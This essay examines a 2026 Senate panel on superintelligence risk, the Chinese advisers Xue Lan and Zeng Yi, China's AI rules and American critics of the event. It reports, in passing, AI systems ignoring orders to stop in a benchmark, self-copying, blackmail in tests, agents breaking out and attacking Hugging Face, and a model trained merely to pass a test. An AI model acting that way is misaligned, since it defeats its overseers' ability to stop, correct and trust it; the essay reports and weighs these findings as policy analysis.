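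Deciding what to inspect an AI model for is also harder than recognizing a rat. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to say when a model becomes dangerous enough to justify compulsory safeguards, and Anthropic's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a company can train a model to pass a particular test without fixing the underlying problem. Regulators could start with simpler requirements, such as proof that a developer can contain its agents and stop them quickly. But an American rule like this would face the same objection as Sanders's moratorium, that it would not bind Chinese developers.

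## Xue Lan and Zeng Yi: their posts and their arguments

Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, Sanders's Chinese guests, advise the Chinese state on AI but cannot make its rules. They knew more than anyone else on the panel about what Chinese developers might accept, though they could not promise anything on those companies' behalf.

### Two advisers to the Chinese state

According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, Xue earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he is still an adjunct professor, and later taught at George Washington University. He now heads Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, a graduate school with students from many countries, and the institute that published the Chinese summary of the panel. Sanders introduced him as a senior fellow at Brookings. He is a nonresident fellow, so he is affiliated with Brookings but doesn't work there. He also sits on UN bodies for public administration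 and internet governance, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue*.

Brookings and the University of Hong Kong list Xue as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Counsellors advise but have no vote on policy. The AI governance committee he chairs belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Tsinghua University's biography of Zeng.

Zeng is a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and works on AI modelled on the brain. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as the founding dean of his Beijing institute, a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, and an expert for UNESCO and the World Health Organization on the ethics of AI. UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng* also lists a fellowship at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and a network he founded on military AI and arms control. An older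 biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge also lists him as a chief scientist at the Tsinghua institute that Xue directs, so the two men already knew each other's work well.

Xue and Zeng both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants a halt to superintelligence, names them and Andrew Yao among the association's leaders. For *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest studied the association through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that it is a coalition of existing institutions, with a Tsinghua address and phone number and an unclear relationship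 with the government. It represents China abroad and advises the government but, unlike the British institute, does not test AI models itself.

These posts show that the Chinese government trusts both men, and they give both a reason not to criticise it in public, but they don't make either man its spokesman. Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, the *Statement on AI Risk*, and MIRI reports that he also signed the call to pause giant AI experiments. Beijing adopted neither as policy. Singer and colleagues think the association's experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophe, and that a speech by Xi Jinping suggests the association may be influencing China's leaders. They also think the government backs it mostly because it wants a part in global discussions.

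The constraint on Xue is easier to see in what he tells Chinese readers. Pekingnology translated an interview he gave in July 2026 to *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. In it he praised Xi's "vision and foresight", credited the Party with always learning, and said there was little reason to expect more from the United States for now. He had said nothing like this to Sanders. But he also told *People's Daily* that loss of control was the most concerning kind of AI risk and that people must keep ultimate control of AI systems. That was more explicit than anything he said on the panel, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that he raises the danger only to slow the Americans down. Zeng had made a similar case to a *People's Daily* commentator in February. The state-run China Daily subtitled it "Better slow than sorry" when it printed it in English as *Superintelligence development*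 (2026).

Fox News described the two men as "Chinese AI governance officials" and Tsinghua as "CCP-funded". It also called Zeng "Li" in one passage and used both men's given names as if they were surnames. "Advisers" is more accurate than "officials". Tsinghua is a public university, and Chinese law puts such universities under the leadership of their Communist Party committees. Tsinghua also does defence research. In 2018 one of its vice-presidents described plans for a laboratory on military uses of AI, under the guidance of the armed forces' science and technology commission.

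This is a good reason for an American engineer to be careful about sharing work with a Tsinghua laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about Xue, who studies public policy. MIT, where Tegmark works, runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon, and few people would judge Tegmark's views on AI by that. The comparison is limited, though, because Tegmark can attack his government's military policy and keep his job, and a dean at Tsinghua could not count on doing the same. Zeng told the panel that scientists need "a very independent role" so they can tell the world the truth. He seems to have had that freedom when discussing the dangers of AI, but neither he nor Xue has it when discussing the conduct of the Chinese state.

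### Trusting AI too much

Zeng agreed with Krueger and Tegmark that the danger is real, but for a different reason. They gave reasons to expect that a superintelligence would have harmful goals. Zeng said that nobody has scientific evidence that one can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, or a practical method for doing so. MIRI quotes him making a similar point to the UN Security Council in 2023, when he said that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons" to protect humankind.

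Zeng's version puts the burden of proof on the companies. It doesn't depend on predicting what a superintelligence would want, so a sceptic can't answer it by finding a flaw in Omohundro's account of AI drives. But new technologies usually lack proof of safety, and most governments allow new software without it. Zeng's argument therefore works only for systems that could do enormous and irreversible harm, and he still needs something like Krueger's reasoning to show that superintelligence is one of them.

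He then said that AI could cause a catastrophe without superintelligence, because people misjudge the AI they already have. In his view, current systems process information without understanding it, but companies encourage the public to believe that these systems do understand, and sometimes that they are conscious. He recalled that when he told a journalist that AI has no emotions, the journalist replied, "I just don't believe you."

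Sanders's summary left out this point. He said he had heard Zeng warn that uncontrolled AI "could escape us", and Zeng politely agreed, although he had just been talking about systems that do not need to escape to cause harm. Zeng's point is a useful addition to the panel's case. The death of Sewell Setzer, a boy who came to treat a program that produces text as someone who loved him, is a good example of what worried Zeng. Researchers disagree about whether today's models understand anything, but people can trust them too much either way.

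One death is very far from a catastrophe for humanity. A catastrophe would require people with much more power to make the same mistake, for instance by letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Zeng said later in the evening that there was no reason to give AI that decision. He had also told Sanders that control depends on whether people hand decisions to AI and whether they can still tell when and how to step in. He said AI now works so fast that people may not notice a risk in time.

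### The 94 risk classes

Zeng also argued that AI is "a mirror". He said that his institute's ForesightSafety Bench had found 94 classes of threat from AI. Each has a counterpart in human society, he said, because AI learns bad conduct from human data and reproduces it. He added that people had already used every harmful behaviour AI had discovered so far, and predicted that AI could eventually use every harmful behaviour people have.

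The 94 classes come from a set of tests for AI models described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Zeng as its last author. Thirty classes cover harmful content, such as hate speech and help with crime. Five cover agents, including whether they cheat or ignore an order to stop. Another 35 cover science, robots, social behaviour, the environment, and catastrophic or existential risks, seven for each. The last 24 cover eight industries, three for each. The classes form 20 broader groups according to the paper's main text, but 22 according to its conclusion.

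The researchers tested 22 models from American and Chinese companies and mostly used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the answers were unsafe. In the test of whether an agent stops when ordered to, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 failed every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 2 per cent of cases and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 in 5 per cent. On questions about people becoming too dependent on AI and losing their own judgement, 17 of the 22 models gave unsafe answers more than 80 per cent of the time, which supports Zeng's worry about misplaced trust.

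However, GPT-5.2 ignored every order to stop but scored a perfect zero on questions about loss of control and power-seeking, a category that includes resistance to shutdown. At least one of these tests must measure something narrower than its name suggests. The questions on catastrophic risk also ask the model only to respond in text to a described situation, which doesn't show what it would do with real tools.

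Tong and colleagues sort the 94 classes by type of harm. They do not match the classes with human conduct, although Zeng told the panel his team had done so. They attribute models' failures mostly to shallow safety training, which teaches a model to avoid forbidden words but not to recognise harmful intent. Some of the classes have no clear human counterpart, such as an AI copying itself onto other computers or misreading a photograph because someone has stuck a misleading label in it.

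Other evidence supports the mirror idea in part. Anthropic investigated the blackmail in its tests and concluded that the model was probably imitating AIs from fiction written by humans. But AI also learns by trial and error. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and grandmasters later learned from its play. The leading companies now also rely heavily on trial and error to train agents. An agent rewarded for reaching a goal can discover a harmful shortcut that nobody wrote down, so cleaning up the human data would remove only some of the danger.

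### What Gödel and Turing proved

Zeng's most technical claim was that AI can probably never be 100 per cent safe, which he called "a scientific fact". He based it on mathematics from the 1930s. David Hilbert had hoped for a system of axioms that could settle every mathematical statement (completeness), never contradicted itself (consistency), and had a mechanical procedure for telling whether any statement followed from the axioms (decidability). According to Zeng, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed that these properties do not hold, so a mathematical proof of perfect safety may not be possible.

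In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to list, has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He also proved that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. This does not mean the system is inconsistent, a distinction Zeng did not make in his quick summary.

Turing's 1936 result is closer to the problem of AI safety. He showed that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker for this existed. Someone could then use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program, runs forever if the checker predicts that the program will stop when given its own text, and stops otherwise. When given its own text, this second program does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a perfect checker cannot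 exist.

The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose someone adds an instruction to any harmless program to do something terrible as soon as it finishes. The new program is dangerous exactly when the original one stops. A perfect safety checker for all programs could therefore also tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do.

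So nobody can build a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program. But developers only need to know about the particular system they are building, and they can design it so that a proof is possible. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. A regulator could also use an imperfect checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, but it is consistent with Turing's theorem.

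The real obstacles to a proof are more practical. The seL4 researchers had a precise specification and several thousand lines of code written with a proof in mind. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "does not harm people". A proof also covers only a simplified description of the world, which may leave out whatever goes wrong. These problems are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove a superintelligence safe, but someone might solve them. Tegmark had argued in a 2023 paper with Omohundro that provably safe systems were the only path to controllable AI of this kind. Neither he nor Zeng mentioned the disagreement.

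Zeng sensibly concluded that developers should make AI as safe as they can before making it more powerful. But if perfect safety is impossible, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and he didn't suggest a level.

### The 2025 statement

That question also affects the petition Zeng mentioned in his first answer, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025, and it has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. Consensus is easier to reach than a mathematical proof, so the prohibition could end even if Zeng is right about Gödel and Turing. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree.

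A Future of Life Institute newsletter names Andrew Yao among the signers. For Xue and Zeng, the evidence from the panel is Zeng's remark that the statement came from "Max and Professor Lan Xue and me, all together". Xue spoke a few minutes later and did not correct him. The remark leaves little doubt about Zeng's support, but it is weaker evidence about Xue, who did not mention the statement or call for a prohibition that evening. In July Xue told *People's Daily* that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to "hit the pause button". Asked whether a pause could work, he warned of the danger of AI improving itself without human engineers and said people must avoid reaching that stage, but he did not say whether he favoured a pause.

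### A kinder superintelligence

Sanders read out an older remark of Zeng's, that a future superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants, and that people who are unkind to other forms of life can't expect kindness from it. Zeng replied that he disagreed with Krueger, who had drawn a much darker forecast from a comparison with extinct animals. He said the way people treat animals today shows only what people are like today, and that they could become more humane and teach AI to be "super altruistic", with real concern for a species weaker than itself. He hoped for a "symbiotic society" of humans, AI and other living things, and asked whether humans had to stay at the top of the pyramid.

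Zeng took some of this from Wang Yangming, a Chinese philosopher who died in 1529 and taught that knowing what is right and doing it cannot be separated. Zeng said that an AI has neither good nor evil before training and takes in both from human data. It would need real understanding to tell good from evil and act on the difference, and he believes present designs cannot give it that understanding. His hope therefore depends on a scientific breakthrough, and he did not claim that the companies are close to building a benevolent superintelligence.

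Anthropic's success in training models with good reasons for refusing to misbehave modestly supports his view, since it suggests that the moral content of training can matter. But this does not require humanity to become kinder first. Developers can choose what to put into the training data, so even a cruel society could in principle build a gentle machine. A very humane society might still make a technical mistake. If Krueger is right that superintelligence is about five years away, there is very little time for human morals to improve.

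Krueger softened his tone more than his position in response. He said that disaster was not guaranteed and that AI could do a great deal of good, but that people needed more time. Neither he nor Zeng wanted anyone to build superintelligence with present methods, but they disagreed about whether superintelligence could ever turn out well for humans if they were no longer in charge. Xue seems closer to Krueger on this. He told *People's Daily* that people are not AI's masters and should treat it as a partner, but he insisted that they keep ultimate control.

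### Why Xue thinks governance lags

Xue spoke more about governments than about machines. When Sanders asked whether the world had come together effectively on AI, he replied that the efforts so far were "not enough and not very effective". He mentioned the series of summits that began in Britain in 2023, a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue planned for July, and called the whole effort fragmented. He gave three reasons: the risks are very uncertain, the technology changes faster than rules can, and geopolitics makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design safeguards together.

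Zeng saw the uncertainty as a reason to hold back, while Xue used it to explain why governments have done so little. People who cannot see a risk clearly, he argued, are slow to change their behaviour.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Zeng co-led with a Cambridge researcher and to which Xue contributed, examined the public record of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most had set up institutions for AI, but fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report makes more cautious claims than Zeng did on the panel. It treats crime, false information and attacks on critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and describes the conditions that could trigger an existential catastrophe as "insufficiently understood". Its contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, and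 it states that it does not represent the position of any individual, so its caution doesn't show that Zeng had changed his mind.

Xue described China's approach as agile, meaning that a government should act quickly even if its first rules have gaps, work with companies to find risks instead of playing "cat and mouse" with them, and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. He also called it adaptive, meaning that China learns by doing. It began with general principles that his committee wrote, then passed basic laws on data and cybersecurity, and later added rules for particular technologies as they appeared.

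This is a reasonable way to govern a technology whose failures are small enough to repair. It is much less reassuring about loss of control, because a government might not survive to learn from the mistake. Xue's exception for clear dangers leaves room for stricter rules, but nobody asked him whether China would use it to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

Xue may also expect the danger to arrive more slowly. In a Tsinghua speech published in July 2026 and translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, he criticised forecasts that human-level AI will arrive within two or three years and inevitably bring trillions of dollars in growth. He said they assume that everything depends on technology. He mainly compared AI to the car, which changed society only after decades of building roads and petrol stations and writing traffic laws. He also recalled Californian regulators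 telling him that self-driving lorries were technically ready for motorways but that drivers' unions would keep them off the road.

That is a strong point about how quickly AI will change the economy, but a weaker one about losing control of it. Unlike a car sitting in a workshop, an AI system can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them, and no trade union or traffic law slowed them down.

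### What China's rules cover

Xue and Zeng described several Chinese measures to Sanders, largely accurately. The best known are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities.

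So China already has something like the inspection Tegmark wanted when he compared AI companies with sandwich shops, but the inspectors look largely for forbidden speech. The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert state power or harms the country's image, alongside more familiar rules on discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. A technical standard from February 2024 requires companies to keep a bank of questions their models should refuse, and the models must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Singer and colleagues report that Chinese institutions test models for outputs that could damage the national image, and that some also test whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals.

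Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, has criticised such rules as an extension of state censorship to chatbots. The criticism is fair. When Sanders asked about children, Xue said that recent rules would ensure that online information was "accurate" and "true", but he didn't mention that the state decides what counts as true on political subjects. The rules could still have a use beyond censorship, because the government could use the same system of assessment and registration to check for dangerous abilities.

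China's 2023 measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public, so they would not have covered a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke out. In this respect they resemble the American rules that Tegmark complained about.

Zeng said that ten ministries had recently jointly released a newer set of rules, the Interim Measures for human-like AI services, which restrict close, human-like interactions with children. An earlier draft, which the internet regulator published in December 2025, would have made companion chatbots remind users to take a break after two hours and hand the conversation to a person when a user talked about suicide. This is close to what Tegmark wanted after speaking to Megan Garcia. It also undermines the argument that American companies would lose to China if they had to protect children, because Chinese companies face rules of this kind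 too.

The measures most relevant to advanced AI are voluntary. Xue said that he and others had persuaded some Chinese companies to sign an updated set of safety commitments at a conference in Shanghai in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports on corporate safety commitments in China from earlier that year, which is consistent with his calling the later set "updated". A company that breaks these commitments may damage its reputation but faces no legal penalty. Singer and colleagues likewise found that China's safety association had let the country join the global discussion without placing binding safety requirements on its most advanced developers. Official interest grew later, and Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to the risk of losing control.

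### The race that Xue rejects

Near the end of the discussion, Xue said people should first correct the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. He said many of the leading companies come from those two countries, but a disruptive invention could change that completely. He described a global race among companies to make the best model that is also safe and reliable.

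His later statements make this hard to accept in full. In July he told *People's Daily* that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to build the largest models. In his Tsinghua speech he discussed how to gain "a genuine advantage" in a long competition, and how China could go from following in technology to shaping it worldwide. He is right that AI is poorly described as a race with a single finishing line, since countries also compete in using it and may lead in different areas. But China and the United States can still be rivals, and many people in both governments plainly believe that they are.

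Xue's practical proposal applies even if the US and China are in a race. He asked them to look for "safe zones" where they share an interest despite their rivalry, and he offered AI safety as the clearest example, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Scientists could develop safety standards, technology and protocols together. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones close the "AI divide", because it would be frightening if a few countries and companies owned the most powerful tools. China has a commercial interest in this too. Xue told *People's Daily* that Chinese companies could expand by installing AI systems in developing countries and would learn from the uses people there found for them.

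He did not explain which research would belong in the safe zones as safe to share with a rival, or how each side would know what the other was doing with it.

### The account from Tsinghua

The summary from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue directs, makes his proposal more definite by adding mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk, neither of which appears in Pekingnology's transcript. Both are sensible ideas, and they may come from notes that Xue did not have time to use. But they would commit governments to much more than joint research would. Each country would have to accept the other's safety checks and share information about its own AI systems with a rival.

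The summary also makes the panel sound more united than it was. It attributes to all four experts the warning that current assessments may underestimate the risk, although only Tegmark and Krueger said Hinton's figure was too low, and Xue gave no estimate. It describes a "rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars" but omits nearly everything Zeng said, including his disagreement with Krueger. That disagreement is one of the better signs that the Chinese speakers had not simply come to endorse their host's opinions.

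Nobody asked whether Beijing would accept a prohibition on superintelligence, or whether Chinese companies were trying to build it. Military AI came up only when Zeng mentioned nuclear weapons. Nobody raised the use of AI for political control. A reader pointed out this omission in a comment under Pekingnology's transcript, and suggested that anyone who doubted the problem should ask a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen Square. Sanders had warned in his opening speech that AI could analyse every email, text and phone call that Americans make, but he did not ask his Chinese guests about their own government, which already monitors and censors its citizens' messages.

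## The case against bringing Chinese experts into the debate

Most of the criticism of the panel came before Xue and Zeng spoke. It began on Monday 27 April 2026, two days before the event, and continued in opinion columns until mid-May. Critics argued that the United States should set the world's standard for AI, that nobody can trust the Chinese government, and that a platform at the Capitol makes a rival look respectable. They also argued that Sanders's policies would slow American companies while China kept building. Few critics made all four arguments, and some shared many of Sanders's concerns.

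### From Bessent's post to the May columns

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helps to run the Trump administration's AI policy, was among the first to object. In a post on X, he accused Sanders of asking "foreign nationals" for instructions on how to regulate American AI. According to Responsible Statecraft, he wrote that the real threat to safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The financial news service Newsquawk also reported the criticism in a headline, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent criticises Senator Sanders over AI regulations* (2026).

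Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, responded the same Monday in a post that Fox News quoted at length. He pointed out that China had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had already moved to Singapore, and had barred the founders from leaving China during its review. He wrote that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles the same technology.

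Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI, called China's involvement "concerning", according to Brecca Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* in the conservative Daily Wire. Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, went much further, calling Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security" in remarks that the left-wing blog Crooks and Liars (2026) quotes. He was speaking on Fox Business, according to Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel*. A clip of his remarks was online by 8:23 on Wednesday morning, more than ten hours before the panel began.

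Sanders answered Bessent and Andreessen that afternoon, arguing that if Trump and Xi could meet, scientists surely could too. He also told reporters that competition with China "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" on making AI safe, according to Semafor.

A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation on AI a dangerous "fantasy" in its headline, according to Pekingnology. Jack Butler rejected US collaboration with China on AI in *Bernie the Dupe*, a column for the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion newsletter. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania told the television host Maria Bartiromo that Sanders's approach was "crazy" given China's espionage and theft of intellectual property, according to Fox's *McCormick Calls Sanders AI Cooperation With China Crazy*. In mid-May Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser in Trump's first term, accused Sanders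 of surrender in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington*.

Paul Steidler showed little concern about the Chinese guests in *Beyond Fearmongering*, written for the Lexington Institute think tank. He complained instead that the forum would do nothing for Vermonters, who pay some of the highest electricity bills in the country.

### Insults and arguments

Much of the criticism was name-calling. According to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*, Bessent compared the panel to asking Hugo Chávez, the late president of Venezuela, how to run the American economy, and added that Sanders had done that too, 20 years ago. He was probably referring to a deal that Sanders helped arrange as a congressman, which supplied Vermonters with cheap heating oil from a company owned by Venezuela. Buying oil from Venezuela is different from taking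 its economic advice, and neither has much to do with AI.

Crawford cited Sanders's visit to the Soviet Union during the Cold War as his evidence that Sanders is a communist. Sanders went in 1988, as mayor of Burlington, to set up a partnership with the city of Yaroslavl. Ronald Reagan was in Moscow for a summit at about the same time.

Crawford also said that Sanders "embraces Chinese communism", which doesn't fit what Sanders has written. In his 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Don't Start Another Cold War*, Sanders argued that the United States could not solve problems such as climate change and pandemics without China. He called it "distressing and dangerous" that Washington was coming to see the relationship as a zero-sum struggle, but he also condemned China's theft of technology and its treatment of the Uyghurs. Because his views on China are older than his alarm about AI, a sceptic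 could fairly reply that he had settled on cooperation as the answer before he had thought much about this problem.

Sanders has also answered an argument by attacking its source. When the *Washington Post*'s editorial board earlier called one of his proposals his "worst idea yet", he replied, according to Common Dreams, that Jeff Bezos owns the *Post* and was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics. That is a good reason to read the paper's AI editorials carefully, just as Tsinghua's ties to the state are a good reason to listen to Xue carefully, but it does not show that the editorial was wrong.

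Crawford's remarks that morning contained insults but no argument about AI, though he had made a serious one the year before. Bessent did make an argument in his post.

### Who writes the rules

Countries often adopt rules and products that already exist, so whoever makes them first can shape what everyone else uses. David Sacks warned that if the United States falls behind in AI, other countries will build Chinese models into their systems and get Chinese censorship and rewritten history along with them. China requires companies to test whether their chatbots refuse politically sensitive questions, which lends his warning some support. If the two governments negotiated a common standard for "safe" AI, Chinese officials might want it to include safety for the Communist Party.

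Sacks also had a worry that applies whoever wins. Stoll quotes him as saying that the biggest risk of AI is Orwell's *1984* rather than *The Terminator*, because people who worry about AI safety always propose "more government centralization and control". He has a point, because governments enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have to know who is running very large numbers of chips and what for. A government that already reads its citizens' messages would accept such monitoring more easily than most Americans would. Nobody on the panel discussed this problem.

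But Bessent's description of the event was wrong. In Pekingnology's transcript, Xue and Zeng describe China's rules when Sanders asks about them, and neither recommends a rule for the United States. Tegmark was the one who told Americans how to regulate AI. Xue and Zeng also did not argue that evening for the UN to do more, although the *Washington Post* wrote that they had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". They may well want that, but Xue mentioned UN bodies as part of an effort he called fragmented and not very effective, and Zeng's only mention of the UN was that he had once briefed the Security Council.

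Bessent's complaint makes sense only if it is about experts from a rival power, rather than foreigners in general. Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada, testified about AI to a Senate committee in 2023, and the Treasury secretary at the time did not object. If the complaint is about a rival power, it depends on the other objections.

The argument also overlooks that in April 2026 the United States had no general safety standard for the world to adopt, as Tegmark had complained. Sanders wanted one, and his moratorium bill would let data center construction resume only after Congress had passed laws that, among other things, required the government to review and approve AI products before release. According to Fox News' *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal China First*, the bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without such rules. Using American chips to make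 other countries regulate AI is a fairly aggressive way to set a global standard. Bessent would no doubt find that standard too strict, but he and Sanders would still agree that the United States should write it.

### Trust and theft

Butler made the fullest case that China is the wrong partner. He wrote that its government has used the best technology it can "create—or steal" to repress minorities and monitor everyone else, and that it wants to displace the United States as the leading world power. He added that reckless Chinese experiments had "in all likelihood" released the virus behind the Covid pandemic. That last claim is stronger than the evidence, as American intelligence agencies disagree about where the virus came from and most of them hold their view with low confidence. His other claims are largely right, and the repression he described would also make it harder for other countries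 to find out if China secretly broke an AI agreement, though he did not spell this out. If an American company broke one, an employee might tell a newspaper or a senator, but a Chinese engineer who did the same could go to prison.

Harrigan's example of Manus is weaker. It shows that Beijing will override a finished business deal when it thinks important technology is at stake. Washington also uses its power over private companies this way, such as when it stops Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Neither case is evidence of whether a government would keep a promise it had made in its own interest.

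The evidence on theft is more direct. On 21 April, eight days before the panel, Crawford and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to a classified briefing from the CIA, the National Security Agency and two departments. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), they wrote that China was trying to "cheat and steal its way to winning". They named three methods: smuggling in chips that the United States has banned from export, Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in data centers elsewhere, and distillation. In distillation, developers train a model on a better model's answers so that it cheaply gains some of the same abilities.

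Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had told another House committee on 16 April that China was running an "illicit campaign" to acquire American AI for authoritarian ends. Former officials later told Crawford's committee that American agencies had not kept up with the campaign, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

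None of these methods requires taking part in a public panel. Anyone could watch the livestream, and the most technical thing in it was Zeng's summary of Gödel. The theft objection is much stronger against what Sanders and Xue wanted to happen next. In a statement on 11 May, Sanders's office called for allowing top scientists to "share technical information" and agree on red lines for dangerous behaviour by AI. Some of that information would be harmless, such as a description of how an agent hid its mistakes. But a method that makes an agent follow instructions reliably for a week would also make it much more useful to an army, and Sanders did not say who would decide what to share.

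Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the conservative Hudson Institute, made a more careful argument than Butler's. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought they were overstated. He said Americans should ask about child safety, lost jobs and the effect on communities, but should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in doing so.

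Sobolik is probably right about the subjects on his list. Congress can protect American children from chatbots without Beijing's help. But he left out loss of control, the subject of the panel, where his advice works least well. If a system trained in China escaped its developers, it could attack computers in Ohio, and no American law would have prevented it. So his position follows naturally from his view that the risk is overstated. Someone who thought the risk was large could share his opinion of the Communist Party and still want to talk to it.

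Butler wrote that Sanders was asking Americans to trust the Communist Party. But Tegmark, making the panel's case, said that a common danger can make countries cooperate "even if they don't trust each other at all", and that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had no deep trust in each other when they negotiated over nuclear weapons. Butler answered the nuclear comparison by arguing that the Soviets often broke their agreements and that only American strength made them comply. This argument about how to enforce a deal should worry Sanders, but it does not show that the two countries should not have talked.

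### A platform at the Capitol

The objection about legitimacy is to the guests' presence, whatever they said. By putting two advisers to the Chinese state on a stage in the Capitol, a senator presents them as independent scientists, and a viewer who hears them describe China's "multi-layer system" of regulation may not know that much of it is censorship. Townhall's column makes this complaint. Grogan wrote that the guests' presence served to legitimise "China's AI playbook" and undercut the administration.

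There is some evidence for it. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue directs, wrote that the scholars had "issued a joint warning at a public meeting on Capitol Hill". The panelists issued no joint statement, and they disagreed on a few important points. The institute could now cite the event to Chinese officials or foreign partners as evidence that Washington takes its director seriously. Sanders also made the problem worse by not asking Xue about censorship when Xue described Chinese regulation.

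The effect was probably small. Brookings had already made Xue a fellow and Zeng had already addressed the UN Security Council, so neither man needed Sanders for credibility. China also gives platforms to Western scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Better questions would have addressed most of the objection without excluding anyone.

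Sanders himself answered by comparing the panel with Trump's trip to Beijing. The comparison works well on legitimacy, because a state visit by an American president does far more for the Chinese government's standing than two professors on a video link. But Trump's defenders could reply that the president has to deal with whoever governs China, and that he can ask for something in return. Sanders gave his guests a platform without asking for anything in return, and used them to persuade Americans about American policy. The comparison shows that talking to China is normal, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint that he had brought one side of a negotiation into a domestic argument.

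### Slowing down while China builds

The objection with the most support was to Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centers, not to the panel. On 25 March, the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented the moratorium, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the idea "idiocy" and said it "simply means China is going to move quicker", according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, called a moratorium "China First" and said the country could have guardrails without handing China the win. A month later, Fox News included Warner's remark in its article on the panel, along with a passage from a February essay by another critic, Representative Brett Guthrie. The article contains no objection from Warner to the Chinese guests, though a hurried reader could have thought it did.

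Grogan wrote that data centers run chatbots but also support military planning, intelligence and cyber operations, and that the war in Ukraine had shown how AI changes fighting. If the United States stopped building data centers, he argued, China would catch up and then start setting the terms.

Crawford had given the security reasoning behind this in a 2025 statement, which the House Intelligence Committee published after it met with industry experts. He said that the leading laboratories "may soon achieve self-improving AI", and that the United States had to get there first because it might then enjoy "an enduring advantage". To do that, he said, it needed more computing power than China. If the feedback loop that Krueger described takes hold, a country that starts six months earlier may be much more than six months ahead a few years later, so even a one-year moratorium could set a country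 back by far more than a year.

At a Hudson Institute event in June 2026, Mast later gave an example of how a very short lead could matter, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). He said that if the US were six days ahead of China in getting a model that finds security holes, it could use that time to repair its own systems, while China could use the same lead to break in.

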